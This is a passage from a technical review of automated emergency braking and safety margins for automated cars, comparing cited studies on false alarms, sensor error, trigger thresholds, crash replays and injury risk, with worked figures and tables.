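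The danger of a needless stop depends on how hard the car brakes and for how long. Suppose the automated car and the car behind it both travel at 30 m/s, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s, then brakes at 6 m/s². The table gives the smallest gap that avoids a collision.

| Needless braking | Gap the car behind needs |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² for 1 s | 3.8 m |
| 8 m/s² for 1 s | 13 m |
| 8 m/s² for 2 s | 29 m |
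| 8 m/s² until the car stops | 64 m |

A driver following 1 s, or 30 m, behind can cope with a brief false alarm but not with a needless emergency stop. Software that releases the brakes as soon as a false detection disappears therefore removes much of the risk.

### Why emergency braking waits

Designers of AEB usually accept late braking to avoid needless braking. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, built a simplified system with typical safeguards. It brakes moderately when TTC falls below 1.6 s and fully below 0.6 s, thresholds taken from a commercial system introduced in 2009. It also ignores any collision prediction that lasts 0.3 s or less. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 6 m during that check alone.

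In tests on about 58,600 km of driving recorded by drones, the system never braked in 36,000 km on ordinary motorway stretches. At urban intersections it braked 169 times in 602 km, about once every 3.6 km, not counting cases where a vehicle left the recorded area too soon to judge. The software received the recorded positions with no simulated sensor error, so any needless braking came mainly from its predictions, which assume that vehicles keep turning and accelerating at their current rates. A wider margin for sensor error would make the system brake more often.

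Needless interventions are difficult to count. Betschinske and Peters distinguish three definitions of a necessary intervention: the driver would expect it, the situation was dangerous by some measure, or a collision would have happened without it. They use the third, calculating where the car would have gone along its recorded path if the driver had not braked and checking whether it would have hit the other vehicle. Two manufacturers that use different definitions could report very different false-alarm rates for the same system.

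AEB has been required in newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024, so even a low rate of needless braking affects many drivers. Betschinske and Peters warn that needless braking also erodes drivers' trust.

### Choosing the trigger and the sensor together

Stöckle (2022), in *Robust Design of Sensors and Functions in Vehicular Safety*, a thesis written in a joint project with Audi, counts a stop that is too early as a failure just like one that is too late. The car has to come to rest at a distance x_end from the obstacle that lies between two limits, with at least a required probability:

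P(x_min ≤ x_end ≤ x_max) ≥ P_min.

The designer can adjust the TTC threshold τ at which the car brakes and the standard deviation σ of the sensor's distance errors. The method searches for the pair with the largest σ that still satisfies the condition, because a less accurate sensor is usually cheaper.

In the main example, the car is 10 m from an obstacle, closes at 10 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², so it needs 5 m to stop. It must stop between 0 and 0.5 m from the obstacle, which means that it has to start braking when the true gap is between 5.5 and 5 m. The sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, each with an independent Gaussian error, and the speed is known exactly. The first reading at or below 10τ metres triggers the brakes. If pₙ is the probability that reading n is that low, the probability of an acceptable stop is

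P is the product of (1 − pₙ) over the readings before the gap reaches 5.5 m, multiplied by one minus the product of (1 − pₙ) over the readings from 5.5 to 5 m.

The first factor is the chance that no reading triggers the brakes too early. The second is the chance that at least one reading triggers them in time.

For a required probability of 99 per cent, the largest tolerable σ is 0.188 m, with a threshold of 0.494 s. That threshold corresponds to a reading of 4.94 m, less than the 5 m the car needs to stop. The rule for a bounded error would raise the threshold above 5 m, but here the best threshold falls as the noise grows, because with 1,000 readings a second, one is almost certain to be short enough to trigger the brakes before the true gap reaches 4.94 m.

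This works only if each reading has an independent error. The last column of the table gives the probability for an error with the same standard deviation that stays constant during the approach.

| σ | Best threshold | Acceptable stops, independent errors | Acceptable stops, constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.507 s | 99.998% | 75% |
| 0.2 m | 0.492 s | 98.6% | 35% |
| 0.3 m | 0.475 s | 92.0% | 20% |
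| 0.5 m | 0.436 s | 74.5% | 9% |

If the error is constant, the best threshold is 0.525 s, the middle of the acceptable range, and σ can be at most 0.097 m for a 99 per cent success rate. The sensor then has to be about twice as accurate as the published figure implies. Errors in tracked distances change slowly, so a designer should measure how long they last before relying on the larger σ.

Stöckle also shows that a poor trigger rule can cause more failures than a poor sensor. A car closing at 10 m/s has to brake at a time to collision of about 0.5 s, and one closing at 20 m/s at about 1 s. With σ = 0.1 m, even the best fixed threshold almost always fails at one of the two speeds. If the rule first subtracts the braking distance from the measured gap, one setting succeeds at least 99.99 per cent of the time at both speeds.

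### The price of certainty

Another way to prevent needless braking is to wait until braking is almost certainly needed. Stellet analysed an AEB system that calculates the deceleration needed to avoid a collision and brakes only when the probability that this exceeds 6 m/s² is at least 90 per cent. Because 6 m/s² is the simulated car's maximum deceleration, the system starts braking at the last possible moment even with exact readings. With uncertain readings, waiting for the probability to reach 90 per cent makes it brake too late to avoid the collision.

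A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s needs a deceleration of v²/(2d), which reaches 6 m/s² when the gap d is 33.3 m. If the estimate of this deceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the system waits until the estimate reaches 6.64 m/s², at 30.1 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 6.2 m/s. If the system required 99 per cent certainty, the impact speed would be 8.1 m/s. These collisions have 90 and 84 per cent less energy, respectively, than one at 20 m/s.

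Stellet models a stereo camera and assumes the tracker is as accurate as statistical theory allows, so the results are upper limits on what a real system with the same camera could achieve. The longest delays occur when an encounter begins close to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, because the camera has little time to collect readings. The delays also grow with distance, as the camera's errors do.

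To estimate the average effect, Stellet weighted the scenarios by the gaps and speeds found in normal car-following and by how hard the lead car braked in 111 real accidents. With a 40 m sensor range and exact measurements, the system removed about 95 per cent of the collision energy. Measurement error reduced this effectiveness by roughly 20 per cent. The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the benefit on motorways, because closing speeds in normal following are mostly below 3 m/s, so the average gives little weight to a car that reaches a stationary queue at high speed.

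Nilsson and colleagues use bounded errors to find how early a system might intervene in the worst case, while Stellet uses probabilities to find the best performance it could reach. If a manufacturer's target exceeds that limit, better software cannot meet it, and the manufacturer must use a better sensor, fit stronger brakes or accept a lower confidence level.

### Replaying real crashes

Maschke, Preu and colleagues (2024) at Volkswagen, in *Assessing Autonomous Emergency Braking*, tested the effect of sensor error by simulating the last five seconds of 1,589 recorded rear-end crashes with AEB added to the car. The crashes came from the German In-Depth Accident Study, a database of investigated accidents. The team compared an ideal radar with one that had random errors and missed detections. They also discuss models that simulate the radar waves themselves, but didn't test them because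 the database rarely describes materials and surroundings in enough detail.

| Outcome | Ideal radar | Radar with errors (median of 1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| System braked, but the cars still collided | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| System did not brake | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Sensor errors reduced the share of crashes avoided by 5.6 percentage points, or about a sixth. The late trigger probably had a much larger effect, since two thirds of the crashes still happened with a perfect sensor. The simulated system brakes at up to 3 m/s² once the time to collision falls to 1.5 s, and at up to 10 m/s² only once it falls to 0.6 s. Even if the brakes responded at once, this schedule could avoid a stationary vehicle only at closing speeds up to 15.5 m/s. Full braking from 1.5 s would work up to 30 m/s. Maschke and colleagues also conclude that earlier intervention could prevent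 many of the remaining crashes.

The simulated measurement errors were small, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 m in distance and 0.1 km/h in speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, an error of 0.3 m changes the time to collision by only 0.03 s. Much of the loss therefore probably came from weak radar signals that delayed detection, and from direction errors that made the other car seem outside the braking car's path. A distance margin would do little to offset late detection or direction errors.

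Maschke and colleagues suggest calculating how uncertain TTC is and adding a safety factor to the trigger, but they did not test this. Their data would also favor any such factor, because every scenario ends in a crash and earlier braking can only help. The simulation includes no ordinary drives, in which earlier braking would cause needless stops. A fair test would replay uneventful traffic with the same settings and count the false alarms.

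### From distance error to injury

Lee and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) calculated the risk of serious injury directly. For each place where the vehicle ahead might come to rest, they multiply four probabilities: that it is there, that the sensor detects it, that the automated car fails to stop in time, and that the impact seriously injures an occupant. They then add up the results. The last probability depends on the impact speed v in km/h:

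1/(1 + e^(8.1231 − 0.0548v)).

It is 0.5 per cent at 50 km/h and 6.6 per cent at 100 km/h.

In the main example, the car drives at 100 km/h and its sensors measure a vehicle 70 m ahead travelling at 50 km/h. The calculated risk is 1.36 × 10⁻⁶, assuming that this vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The risk rose as the standard deviation of the sensor error increased from 1 to 5 m, and fell steeply once the gap exceeded 60 m. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s² for both vehicles, the car needs a gap of 50 m. The risk falls beyond 60 m because the car then has at least 10 m to spare, which is twice the largest standard deviation.

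A vehicle the sensor misses adds a risk that a longer measured gap cannot reduce. For a car at 100 km/h with a 100 m sensor range and no vehicle detected, Lee and colleagues calculate a risk of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the next second. Repeated every second, that would mean a serious injury about every 116 hours, a rate over a thousand times the German motorway rate given earlier. The figure is high because the calculation assumes that an unseen vehicle is always somewhere within range. It is therefore not an accident rate, though it can help to compare sensors.

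The method also leaves out ghosts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that needless braking can cause rear-end collisions, but they set this risk to zero for now because it depends on the car behind. As in the crash replay, a longer gap therefore always reduces the calculated risk. In a simulation, they let the car overtake when its risk exceeded 10⁻⁵, and the method would treat a false alarm that triggered this manoeuvre as harmless.

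### Sizing the envelope to a chosen risk

Bernhard and colleagues, as described earlier, set one acceptable probability for the whole RSS envelope instead of a separate limit for each error.

The table extends the earlier example to stricter probabilities and adds the effect on traffic. As before, the errors are independent and Gaussian, 1 m in distance and 1 m/s in the lead car's speed. The worst-case column sets each error separately to its limit for the chosen probability, while the next column applies that probability to the whole envelope.

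| Chosen probability | Added distance, worst case | Added distance, whole envelope | Vehicles per hour, whole envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 0 m | 0 m | 2,790 |
| 2.3% | 9.3 m | 7.5 m | 2,330 |
| 0.13% | 13.7 m | 11.1 m | 2,170 |
| One in a million | 21.2 m | 17.1 m | 1,930 |

Applying the probability to the whole envelope shortens the margin by about a fifth without exceeding the chosen risk. Reducing that risk from 2.3 per cent to one in a million adds another 9.6 m to the margin and reduces the lane's capacity by 17 per cent. A worst-case envelope built on a true hard limit on sensor error does not depend on a Gaussian error distribution, but it is longer.

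Bernhard and colleagues compared their envelope with several other safety designs in a simulated motorway merge. They report that the designer can trade safety against performance by setting the risk level, and that the result depends on how uncertain perception is. A merging car needs a safe distance both in front and behind, so any margin is added twice. With exact readings, the car in the example needs a gap of 72.5 m, including its own length, but with 11.1 m added at each end it needs 94.7 m. If gaps vary at random around an average of 90 m, the share that is long enough falls from 45 to 35 per cent.

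### Ways to shrink the margin

A better sensor helps most when it improves the measurement that contributes most to the margin. In the 0.13 per cent row, the error in the lead car's speed would alone require 10.7 m of added distance, and the error in measured distance only 3 m. If a Doppler radar reduces the standard deviation of the speed error from 1 to 0.1 m/s, and the car knows its own speed accurately, the total added distance falls from 11.1 to 3.2 m. The lane could then carry about 2,570 vehicles an hour instead of 2,170, a gain of 19 per cent at the same risk.

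Sensor fusion shortens the safety margin only slightly when it is used to measure distance more precisely. Averaging two independent distance sensors, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, reduces the standard deviation to 0.71 m but shortens the added distance by only 0.2 m. Fusion is more useful for rejecting false detections. A car that brakes hard only when two sensors agree has fewer false alarms, but it also misses any obstacle that either sensor misses.

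The bound can also vary with conditions, if the car recognises them reliably. With the earlier bounds of 1 m in clear weather and 10 m in fog, a car that drives in fog 5 per cent of the time would have an average margin of 1.45 m, compared with 10 m if it always allowed for fog.

Driving more slowly shortens both the gap and its margin. At 20 m/s, the same two cars need 18.3 m with exact readings and 7.6 m more for error at the 0.13 per cent level, compared with 33.75 m and 11.1 m at 30 m/s. The lane also carries more vehicles at 20 m/s, about 2,330 an hour, because the required gap shrinks by a larger proportion than the speed. However, a 10 km journey takes nearly three minutes longer.

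A car can avoid some needless braking without changing its safety margin. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a method for cars with a monitor that detects perception failures. When the monitor detects one, the software constructs a plausible alternative version of the surroundings and compares the risk of the planned path in that version with its risk in the surroundings as first perceived. The car makes a safety manoeuvre only if the plan is substantially more dangerous in the alternative. For example, the car should slow down if the monitor suspects that a vehicle reported on the hard shoulder is really in the car's lane, but it can drive on if the doubt is whether a vehicle two lanes away is a van or a lorry.
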